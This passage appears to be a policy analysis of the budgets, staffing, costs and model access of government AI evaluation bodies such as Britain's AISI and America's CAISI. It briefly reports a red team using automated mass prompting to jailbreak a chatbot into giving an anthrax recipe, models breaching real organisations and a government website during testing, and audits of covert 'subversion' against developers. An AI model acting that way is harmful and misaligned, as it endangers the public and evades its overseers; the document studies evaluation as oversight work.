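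None of this money is for placing evaluators inside AI developers. The closest thing to public support for private evaluators is a government scheme that buys research and development from British companies. The scheme now covers AI assurance, which means checking AI systems for customers or regulators. But techUK points out that the government's plan to build up independent assurance firms still has no dedicated funding.

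### Is AISI six times or eight times as rich?

In the summer of 2026, Transformer wrote that AISI had "almost six times the funding of CAISI". That November, the Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The difference mainly reflects whether the American total includes the loan, rather than a fall in CAISI's relative funding.

At $1.34 to the pound, AISI's £60 million a year is about $80.5 million. That is 8.05 times the $10 million appropriation, which matches "about one-eighth", but only 5.4 times $15 million, which is a little low for "almost six". AISI's 2025/26 budget of £66 million, or about $88.6 million, fits better at 5.9 times $15 million. So Transformer probably used the older British figure and the larger American one, though exchange rates move and the match doesn't prove it.

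The ratio of six is better for comparing what the two bodies could spend in 2026, because it includes the loan, which can buy computing time just as the appropriation can. The ratio of eight leaves the loan out and is better for comparing what each government has committed. Both ratios are already out of date. If the October money brings AISI to between £90 million and £100 million a year, it will have 12 or 13 times the American appropriation, or eight or nine times the appropriation and the loan together. H.R. 9363 would bring the ratio back to about six if Congress appropriated the full $20 million.

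These ratios compare two institutions, and the US government also tests models elsewhere. They still matter because an institution's budget limits how many developers it could work with at once.

### What the money has bought

The American centre has averaged about sixteen evaluations a year, with at most about $625,000 of appropriated money for each. The true figure must be lower, because the centre also does other work, such as the standards initiative for AI agents it launched in February 2026. At $625,000 each, testing 30 releases a year would cost nearly $19 million, close to what H.R. 9363 would authorise. But there is no reason to think the centre's past evaluations were as thorough as the 40 evaluator-weeks assumed earlier would allow. By this calculation, $20 million would pay for testing every important release at the centre's usual depth, but little else.

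AISI has done far more than CAISI by another measure, the vulnerabilities credited to each in developers' system cards. Developers publish these documents, also called model cards, with each major model to describe its abilities and how it was tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Transformer found none credited to CAISI in either. This is good evidence that AISI's work reaches the people who can fix a model before its release. It is weaker evidence that CAISI found nothing, because two documents are a small sample, developers decide whom to credit, and an American agency may pass on its most serious findings privately.

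AISI would be expected to find more in any case, since it has more than three times the staff and almost six times the money. It therefore has up to twice as much to spend per employee. Some of that presumably goes on computing, contractors and purpose-built tests such as the Zero Energy range.

The public has been getting less from American spending on evaluation than it once did. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. CAISI kept testing, so the government may have learned as much as before, but other evaluators could no longer check its results or build on its methods. AISI still publishes, as it did with the Zero Energy results, and its work also reaches the British Prime Minister. It briefed him on the growing risks in a letter that was made public at his request, and its chief technology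 officer, Jade Leung, is also his adviser on AI.

### Would more money help without more authority?

Transformer argues that CAISI's main problem is that nobody has to act on its findings or advice. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among officials and business leaders close to the president. Developers have no legal duty to follow CAISI's advice either. On this view, even a budget as large as AISI's might not give CAISI the authority to do its job. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

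The reply, made in City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), is that the centre has a sensible job and too little money to do it. The British institute, AISI, gives this view some support. It has no regulatory powers either, but ministers and developers use its findings, at least partly because it has the people and equipment to find things they would otherwise miss. Good results give an evaluation body some influence without legal powers, and even a body with those powers would have little to enforce without results.

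The EU AI Office's powers to enforce the AI Act against frontier developers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, which would make it the first regulator with binding authority over them. But according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the office lacked the capacity to test models for manipulation, meaning attempts to talk users into harmful beliefs or acts. The charity gave $700,000 to two non-profits that were developing such tests for the office before the deadline. A funder has reason to stress the gap that its grants fill, but if grants this small affected whether the office was ready, the office's own budget for this risk must have been very small.

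AISI lost access to new models in September 2026, even though its budget was several times the size of CAISI's. The money gave it no power to insist on access, and another £120 million would not have restored access sooner. The British government had to work with the White House to keep AISI's access, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*, and by 12 October AISI was testing the newest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

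CAISSI lacks both money and authority. It cannot test every important model in depth on $10 million a year, and only more money will change that. But more money would not make the administration publish the results or act on them. H.R. 9363 would help a little with both problems. The legal footing it would give the centre may help more than the extra $10 million, because experts are more likely to join an institution they expect to survive the next change of director. The bill would also require a study of whether the centre needs wider powers, a larger budget or a home outside NIST. Congress would be wise to wait for that study before deciding on $100 million, but the centre could make good use of the first $20 million now.

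## What staff does an evaluation body need, and can government hire them?

An evaluation body might need 36 evaluators to cover 30 releases a year, and they cannot all have the same training. A biologist who can tell whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work may not know how to build the software that runs the same question through the model a thousand times. Britain has hired more than a hundred technical staff for this work, so governments can recruit some of these people. But they hire slowly and pay far less than the companies whose models they test.

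### The jobs, and which of them developers can share

| Role | What the person does | One developer or several? |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation researcher | designs experiments that get a model to show its full ability, including attacks on its safeguards | several, when testing from outside |
| Evaluation engineer | builds and maintains the test software and simulated networks | several |
| Cyber, biology or chemistry specialist | chooses tasks that would matter to a real attacker and judges the answers | several |
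| Statistician | works out how many runs a test needs and whether a difference between models is real | several |
| Security staff | keep AI agents inside the test and protect developers' confidential material | several |
| Access lead | negotiates what the team may see and publish | several, though each agreement is separate |
| Report writer | explains the results to ministers, developers and the public | several |
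| Resident investigator | reads internal records, follows training and interviews staff | one |

In practice the jobs overlap. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed in September 2026, distinguished research scientists, who choose the questions and are responsible for the conclusions, from research engineers, who build the systems needed for the experiments. People could alternate between the two roles. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a recipe for anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied.

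An algorithm like that can be used on the next company's model with little change, and so can a biologist's marking scheme. A resident investigator's knowledge is much harder to transfer. Someone who has spent two months learning how OpenAI keeps its training records would have to start again at Anthropic. They would also know things OpenAI doesn't want a rival to learn, so neither company is likely to welcome an evaluator who alternates between them.

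A sensible embedded programme would therefore put a few residents in each company and keep most specialists in a shared group that supports them. Some of this division already exists. According to Reuters, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing only the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, while METR's employees work inside the company on a much wider range of questions. Even with only six residents at each of the five leading American developers, the programme would need 30 people, not counting shared specialists such as statisticians.

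### How large are the existing teams?

The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI had roughly 100 employees. This is probably a count of technical staff, because AISI said in March that it had over 100 technical staff, and in June it listed separate policy, operations and strategy teams. That is more than the 36 evaluators needed, or even the 80 that a busy fortnight might require, but many of AISI's researchers study safeguards, alignment and other long-term problems. The institute could not move them all to testing without abandoning that research.

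Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests CAISI had about 30 people, or somewhat more if the comparison included AISI's non-technical teams. A staff of 30 would fall short of 36 evaluators even if everyone ran tests. CAISI did have some very good people, including Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on aligning models before becoming the centre's head of AI safety.

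The EU AI Office's headcount and budget cover enforcement as well as testing. Founders Pledge's grants for manipulation tests suggest that in early 2026 too few of the office's employees could run an evaluation.

The private teams are smaller still. METR had about 35 employees in 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, and in October six of them were working inside Anthropic. Placing six at each of the five American developers would take 30 people, almost the whole organisation. Apollo Research, which began as a non-profit, was one of the four assessors OpenAI chose in November. It is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, as thezvi reported. That is about 100 evaluator-weeks, two and a half times the 40 assumed earlier for testing one release.

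### Can six people audit a frontier developer?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag the day after Anthropic announced METR's access that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that evaluators with the same access as employees would also have as much to read, including risk reviews, training documentation, incident reports and test results. Six people who also had to design their own evaluations would spend most of their time keeping up, and would still leave some of the material unread. He had seen this in security audits of large organisations, where two auditors found real problems in the areas they reached but could say nothing reliable about the rest.

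By reading a random sample of records of AI agents' work, a small team can get good evidence that sabotage is rare, but it cannot rule sabotage out. Suppose the evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen records and find no sign of sabotage. A standard rule for samples with no bad cases puts the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, at about three divided by the sample size, or one in a thousand here. If the company's agents had completed a million tasks, the result would be compatible with as many as a thousand acts of sabotage, and a single serious incident can be enough to cause a disaster. The calculation also assumes that the evaluators would recognise sabotage when they saw it.

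Evaluators will have to use AI models, which can search all million records. The team will then need to find out how often the search misses something, which is a separate research project.

A small team can settle a narrow question, which is the best answer to Krell. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 evaluator-weeks, less than the evaluator time assumed for testing one model. The project was also separate from the team of six, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed out in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating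 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The number mattered because Anthropic had promised extra precautions if AI sped up its progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. In August the company had put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about AI systems that improve themselves, that METR got 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private figures. The company's statement was accurate, but outside readers could not have told from it how close the speed-up was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible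 that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed its threshold, partly because of what it expected from its next models.

The philosopher Toby Ord disputed the estimate. He argued that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that the speed-up falls to about 1.4 after allowing for this. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A larger team would have faced the same redactions. More people might have helped with the analysis, since METR changed its view several times as new information came in, but 28 evaluator-weeks were enough to produce a finding that the company had to take seriously.

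A narrow question is not always a small one, however. Apollo will test four claims about "subversion", meaning a model working covertly against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Six people can make real progress on the second and fourth claims by running experiments. The third claim is that something never happened anywhere in a very large body of records, and Krell's objection applies directly to it. Apollo has said it will report the questions it could not assess, and those seem most likely to come from the third claim.

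Krell is right that nobody should take the findings of six people as assurance about a whole company. He proposed judging Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable. The amount of work agents do inside the company may be a better guide to how many evaluators are needed, because it determines how much there is to check. A government planning an embedded team would do well to decide which questions the team should answer before deciding how many people to hire.

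### How far apart are public and private pay?

AISI advertised its red-team jobs at five levels, paying £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Each salary is a base plus a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The jobs are outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital and technical staff. The institute also contributes an extra 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, about £21,600 a year at the top level, but nothing on the allowance.

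AISI's top salary is about $194,000. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, puts the top of US federal pay scales at about $250,000 and calls this a fraction of what industry pays even an average AI specialist. METR, a charity, advertised jobs at up to $503,000, twice the federal ceiling and more than two and a half times AISI's. Developers can pay much more, and The New York Times reported that many AISI employees had turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Those packages presumably were offered to sought-after researchers and consisted largely of shares, so they exaggerate the gap for a junior engineer.

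AISI could afford to pay more. Thirty-six evaluators at the middle of its pay range, about £110,000 each, would cost £4.6 million a year, including pensions but not payroll taxes. Before the October Budget, AISI had planned to spend £60 million a year, and the evaluators would take up less than 8% of that. At METR's top rate of £375,000, their salaries would total about £13.5 million, less than a quarter of the planned spending. The obstacle is the ceiling on public salaries. Ministers could raise it, but they would have to explain to nurses and teachers why young evaluators earn so much.

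CAISSI has both problems. Paying thirty-six people at the $250,000 ceiling would take $9 million of its $10 million annual appropriation, leaving $1 million for computing, offices and all other staff.

Higher pay would not fully solve the hiring problem. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said her organisation is limited mainly by talent rather than money. METR had struggled to find enough researchers even at its salaries, and it went on to secure commitments of about $71 million over six months, seven times CAISI's yearly appropriation. If so few people can do the work, a government that raises its pay may just hire evaluators away from METR or Apollo. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced plans to recruit national security experts in the second half of the year, which puts Apollo in direct competition with the state. The supply of evaluators can grow in the long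 run, because good machine-learning engineers can learn to evaluate models, but somebody experienced has to teach them.

### What governments do about the gap

The US government has tried to simplify hiring. In September 2026, CAISI advertised for evaluators under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the normal federal process when it cannot find enough candidates. CAISI did not have to rate and rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. It still limited résumés to two pages, and its reviewers read only the first two pages of longer ones.

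There is little evidence that direct hiring has filled the posts. It shortens the paperwork but doesn't raise the salary. CAISI had appealed for AI experts the previous December, in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. It needed them to carry out seventeen tasks that the administration had given it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. Nine months later it was still recruiting. It could as easily have been expanding as struggling to fill posts, but its budget had not grown.

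Britain's technical allowance has a better record. It lets AISI pay £145,000 instead of £75,000, and the institute has attracted over 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI also attracts staff with early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and a direct line to the Prime Minister, which some people care about more than money. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who helps to lead its red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

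Fixed "tours of duty" require people to accept the lower salary for only a few years. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that he wanted talented people to come to CAISI on this basis, according to FedScoop. CAISI's advertised posts can run for up to four years without a new competition. Some of AISI's staff already describe their jobs this way. A broader American scheme, Tech Force, recruits people early in their careers for two-year government posts. The Treasury "has leaned in very heavily" on it, an official said in FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent*. This is decent evidence that junior technologists will accept short contracts, but much weaker evidence that experienced evaluators will, because they have better alternatives.

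Secondments and fellowships avoid the pay ceiling because a person's usual employer or a charity can pay them. AISI accepts secondees, and CAISI's December appeal mentioned guest researchers and partnerships with non-profits. Neither source indicates how many people came this way or how long they stayed. Secondment works best for staff from universities and the intelligence agencies. An engineer on loan from Anthropic would know a great deal about frontier models, but a conflict of interest would all but rule out their helping to test models from Anthropic or its rivals.

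### Clearance, shares and departures

Candidates who accept the salary must still pass AISI's hiring process, which has up to six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders, and includes a technical test. Successful applicants need baseline security clearance, including a criminal record check, before they start work. AISI strongly prefers people who could also pass a counter-terrorist check, and some jobs require a higher level of clearance. Evaluators without the right clearance can't use secret intelligence, and access to it is one of a government institute's main advantages over private testers.

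Citizenship requirements further narrow the pool of candidates in the US. According to NIST, CAISI required US citizenship for a research scientist post, which rules out anyone working in California on a visa. AISI may be able to hire applicants of any nationality, including Americans.

Share ownership is a more awkward problem, because the people who know most about frontier models often own shares in the companies that make them. CAISI's staff must disclose their financial interests within 30 days of starting and again every year. They may then have to choose between selling their shares and staying out of decisions that affect the shares' value. Staying out is impractical at a body that tests only a handful of companies. An evaluator who owned Anthropic shares, for example, and so couldn't work on Anthropic or its competitors, would have almost nothing to do.

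People who sell their shares in an AI developer to join an evaluation body may give up large gains. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. His stake would have grown less, because new investment dilutes existing stakes, but he still called the decision "expensive". An engineer leaving a developer before its stock market listing would face the same choice about most of their savings.

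New staff at CAISI may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless someone certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The decision depends on the agency's needs as well as the person's performance. Someone giving up half their income or more to join might reasonably want more job security.

Government also loses staff after hiring them. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI had "experienced departures". CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration also planned to move out three of the centre's senior officials, about a tenth of its staff of 30. They would still work on AI policy, but the centre would lose their knowledge of how it tested models.

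Tours of duty make departures routine. If 36 evaluators each stay for two years, the body has to replace 18 of them every year to stay the same size. If newcomers need three months to become fully useful, they spend an eighth of their tour learning the job. Four-year tours would halve both figures, to nine replacements a year and a sixteenth of each tour. The longer tour is worth paying for, particularly for residents, who have to learn a company's internal systems as well as their own employer's.

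### From a budget to a finished test

Suppose a government gives its institute enough money on 1 April 2027 to hire 12 more evaluators. The timings below are fairly optimistic assumptions.

| Period | What happens | Testing capacity of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | managers agree the posts and advertise them | none |
| May to June | candidates go through the hiring stages | none |
| July to September | recruits wait for clearance and work out their notice | none |
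| October to December | recruits start work and learn the job | half |
| January to March 2028 | recruits work normally | full |

At the rate used in the staffing formula, 12 people supply 396 evaluator-weeks in a normal year, but only about 149 in this first year. At 40 evaluator-weeks per release, that is enough to test fewer than four releases, compared with almost ten the following year. If a minister had announced the money in October 2026, the first recruit would have started work a full year later. By then, at the pace of recent years, the lead among frontier models would have changed about seven times.

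An institute can shorten the delay by recruiting before it needs to. AISI had three technical or programme jobs open in the summer of 2026, with deadlines in July, August and September, so it probably had a list of good candidates by the October Budget. It could also start security clearance early for the best of them. Recruiting and clearing people early is easier for a body with a plan that runs to 2030. CAISI depends on Congress for money each year, so it might not be able to pay the people it had promised jobs.

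## What computing, tools and facilities does testing require?

Salaries for 36 evaluators would use only a small part of AISI's budget. The rest has to cover the institute's other staff and research, and everything the evaluators need to run tests. Some of what they need is cheap, but a single laboratory trial can cost nearly $2 million.

The prices in the table come from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which describes a test built from 68 unsolved mathematics problems, and from METR (2026), an essay on what one evaluator learned from running a biology trial. Each price is a single example, so the prices give only a rough idea of scale.

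| Part of the cost | What it pays for | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | running a model on a fixed set of tasks | about $20,000 for one attempt at each of 68 problems |
| Computing for elicitation | more attempts, larger budgets, better tools | over $220,000 for all attempts at the same problems |
| Task building | writing, checking and replacing tasks | about $0.4m and $2.9m for two biology benchmarks |
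| Human baselines and uplift trials | recruiting people and scoring their work | $1.9m for one trial |
| Specialist laboratories | space, equipment and materials | presumably part of the same $1.9m |
| Secure facilities | isolated networks, monitoring, protected storage | seldom priced separately |

### Why the cost of a run keeps changing

Epoch AI's test gives a model $300 of computing and 72 hours for each of 68 unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check the reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Nearly every attempt used up its budget, so one round with all five models must have cost about $100,000.

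Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different tools, and it solved three more problems. This raised the total cost of testing Astra to eleven times that of the official run. The successful attempts at these problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so the $300 limit would have stopped all of them. If the tasks had been cyberattacks, an evaluator who kept to the limit would have reported that the model couldn't carry out an attack that a user could get it to complete for as little as $63 more.

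*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), a study from the MIT FutureTech group, combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Each year, the cost of running the best available model on three common benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18, while the cost of reaching any given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10. Both can be true because the best models do much more computing per answer. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the next small improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the bill still rises tenfold. The estimate for the best models rests on few data points, only seven for one benchmark, so it is a poor basis for a long-range budget.

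An evaluation body should therefore expect the cost of repeating last year's tests to fall even as the cost of testing the best current models rises. It should also spend more per attempt than an ordinary user would today. If prices keep falling at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, the solution that cost $1,384 will cost about $140 to $280 in a year.

### How the margin of error drives the bill

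The cost of running a test is simple to write down:

cost = tasks × runs per task × cost per run

The number of runs is the hardest to choose. A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, as Astra did with three of the Erdős problems, so a score from a single run per task is partly luck. The example below uses 68 tasks at $300 a run and assumes the worst case for precision, an even chance of completing each task. The 95% margin of error is then 1.96 × √(0.25 / total runs).

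| Runs per task | Total runs | Cost | Margin of error on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | $20,400 | ±12 percentage points |
| 4 | 272 | $81,600 | ±6 points |
| 16 | 1,088 | $326,400 | ±3 points |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the cost of testing. With four runs per task, an evaluator still couldn't say with confidence that a model scoring 55% was better than one scoring 50%. Giving one test in one subject to each of 30 releases, with sixteen runs per task, would cost $9.8 million a year, almost all of CAISSI's appropriation.

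Real margins of error are often smaller, because many tasks are either easy or impossible for a model. Evaluators can also repeat cheaper tests more often. Epoch AI has run some benchmarks 8 to 16 times on a model, but it runs its harder collection of open mathematics problems four times and limits how much text the model may produce in each attempt (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Repeated runs improve only the estimate for the tasks tested. To learn how well the model does on cyberattacks or biology in general, evaluators need more tasks.

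Rare behaviour is the most expensive to look for. If a model does something dangerous in one run in a hundred, evaluators need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At $300 a run, one task would cost $90,000. Evaluators will therefore need short, cheap tasks to look for rare behaviour, even though it may be more likely to appear in long ones.

### Building tasks and comparing models with people

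The two biology benchmarks in the table are the Virology Capabilities Test, which cost an estimated $0.4 million to build, and LAB-Bench, which cost $2.9 million. If a body tested 30 releases a year on a $2.9 million benchmark, the building cost per release would be about $97,000 if the benchmark lasted one year, or $32,000 if it lasted three. Models now score near the maximum on many tests within months, so the higher figure is safer for planning.

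Epoch AI kept its building costs down by reusing other people's work. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had already catalogued the Erdős problems, and he chose 68 of the 652 that were still unsolved. A Google project had translated 50 of them into Lean. But the problems are public, so solutions will end up in the training data of later models. A public body can avoid this by keeping its tasks secret, though it then has to pay for writing them. NIST took a step in this direction in July 2026 with a platform that provides exclusive data for grading models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

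Evaluators also need human baselines, meaning scores from people who attempt the same tasks. In one such comparison, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The result depends on choices such as whether people can use the internet, how long they have and whether they have any reason to try hard. The AI Security Institute lists these choices among its open design questions.

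Any baseline that relies on paid experts will cost more as models take on longer tasks. Suppose a task takes an expert 16 hours and the expert charges $150 an hour. One attempt costs $2,400, and three attempts at each of 50 such tasks cost $360,000.

### The novice biology trial

A baseline compares a model with people, while an uplift trial measures how much the model helps them, which matters more for misuse. The largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76).

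For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no protocols or instructors and had to choose their own materials from a stock list. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Assessors scored the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

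The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

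The trial is evidence against large effects from those models, but it was too small to rule out moderate ones. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. At this trial's average of $12,400 per participant, 500 people would cost $6.2 million. The actual cost should be lower, because METR reports that most of the costs are fixed.

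A computer-based study dated eight days later gave a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. The findings are compatible, since someone can learn the right answer from a model and still contaminate the cells. But a government that funded only computer-based studies would probably overestimate what novices could do in a laboratory.

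Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last laboratory session on 22 August 2025. Four frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it, so the trial provides little evidence about either. By the time the results appeared, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3 Codex, neither of which the participants had used. The findings are even weaker evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

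No developer will delay a model's release for an eight-month trial in which novices learn to grow cells. METR proposes running such trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check whether the quick tests done before each release predict what happens in a laboratory. This is a good plan for models that stay on a developer's servers, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, but it does not work for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

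At $1.9 million each, two trials a year would take 38% of CAISI's appropriation but less than 5% of AISI's planned £60 million. People who can run the trials would be harder to find than the money. The first trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, which is more labor than the 160 evaluator-weeks assumed earlier for testing four releases.

### Containment as a budget item

Cyber tests need a safe place to run as well as computing. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The attack on Hugging Face also began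 in a cyber test. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website for health statistics during training.

AISI's August report of agents acting against real people showed that a well-funded public institute could make the same kind of mistake. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations. Such a halt can stop an outside evaluator's work even if the evaluator's own systems are secure.

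Containment costs money in two ways. An evaluation body has to build a network that the model can't leave, watch the runs as they happen and have someone ready to stop them. It also has to replace whatever the model would normally get from the internet. Epoch AI, for example, cuts off internet access to keep models from finding published solutions, and supplies an offline collection of mathematics papers instead. A cyber test requires far more, because the imitation company that the model attacks needs working software, accounts and traffic. If the imitation is too bare, the evaluators will underestimate what the model could do on a real network.

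A security failure can cost more than the equipment needed to prevent it. If an incident keeps 12 cyber evaluators from testing for six weeks, the body still pays their salaries but loses 54 evaluator-weeks at the rate used in the staffing formula, more than the 40 assumed for a full test of one release. Security staff and isolated networks should therefore be in the budget from the start, as they would be for a laboratory that handles pathogens.

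### Free credits from the companies under test

Developers can lower these bills by giving evaluators free use of their models. The largest recent British example is for the new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will not test models, and none of it is for AISI. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide the lab with up to £200 million in model credits. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* gives the split as £100 million from each company. OpenAI's share also covers computing, and Anthropic will add technical support, according to the government statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

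The credits are worth twice the £100 million the government is putting into the Lab, enough to pay for about 1,200 efforts the size of Epoch AI's work with Astra on the Erdős problems. They presumably cost the companies less than face value, since a developer's prices normally include a margin. A body short of money would find a similar offer hard to refuse.

Credits would be a riskier gift for an evaluator than for the Lab. A developer could let them run out after an unwelcome report, and credits for one company's models can't pay for staff or for tests of another company's models. Credits could also distort comparisons. If Anthropic gave an evaluator ten times as many credits as Google did, the evaluator could test Anthropic's models far more thoroughly and would probably find more problems, which would make them look more dangerous than Google's.

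An evaluation body that accepts credits can limit the harm by setting the same testing budget for every developer and recording all usage at its normal price. Epoch AI already meters its Erdős test this way, using each model's standard prices (*FrontierMath Erdős*). With these records, an evaluation body would know how much cash it would need if the credits stopped. It should hold enough cash to finish the tests it has begun.

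### Shared tools and automated graders

Much of the software for testing is free. AISI built Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations, and released it for anyone to use. It handles prompts, multi-turn conversations, the tools that let a model act as an agent, and grading. A small institute that adopts it can have its engineers work on test tasks instead of basic software. It can also run another organization's test without rebuilding it, which makes results easier to compare. However, a mistake in a shared tool could affect the results of everyone who uses it.

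AI systems can do more of the testing work. They already grade written answers, and they could search records for signs of cheating or for bad advice from a model. The biology trial left hundreds of pages of conversations to search in this way. How much checking the automated work needs depends on the task. Software can confirm that a model found the hidden flag in a cyber test, and it can check a Lean proof line by line, but someone still has to make sure that the software is checking the right thing. Epoch AI had AI translate 18 of its 68 problems into Lean, and it is seeking outside specialists to review the translations because its staff are not experts in the language.

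Tests graded by software may also understate a model's ability. An OpenAI model solved one Erdős problem with an 18-page proof written for human readers. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to include a proof of an established result that the short version could cite. A model that could find the proof but not translate it into Lean would score zero on a test that required the Lean version.

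Experts still need to check the grading of answers that require judgement, and the AI Security Institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. The workload can be manageable if experts check a random sample. Suppose a grader marks 10,000 answers and experts re-mark 300 of them without finding a mistake. The grader's error rate is then probably below 1%. At ten minutes an answer, the check takes 50 hours. The experts would have to repeat it when the grader changes or when a new model writes answers unlike those in the sample. Using a grader from a different developer than the model under test would also be wise, since two models trained by the same company may make the same mistakes.

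## What access does an evaluation team need, and when?

Computing power and automated graders help evaluators only with the material a developer lets them see. A team with a paying customer's login can find out whether a chatbot will explain how to grow a pathogen, but not whether the same model misled the engineers who used it last month.

### From a customer's login to a desk

| Access | What the evaluator can use | A question that needs it |
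|---|---|---|
| Public interface | the product as customers get it | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help? |
| Safeguards removed | a version trained or set up not to refuse | What could the model do for someone who got past its safeguards? |
| Visible reasoning | the text a model writes while it works out what to do | Did the model notice a rule before breaking it? |
| Internals and checkpoints | the numbers inside the model, and versions saved during training | Does the model behave well only when it recognises a test, and when did a bad habit appear? |
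| Records and staff | logs, monitoring data, internal reports, conversations | Has the model already misbehaved inside the company, and did anyone notice? |

Developers can grant these kinds of access in any order. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees, before it had desks at Anthropic.

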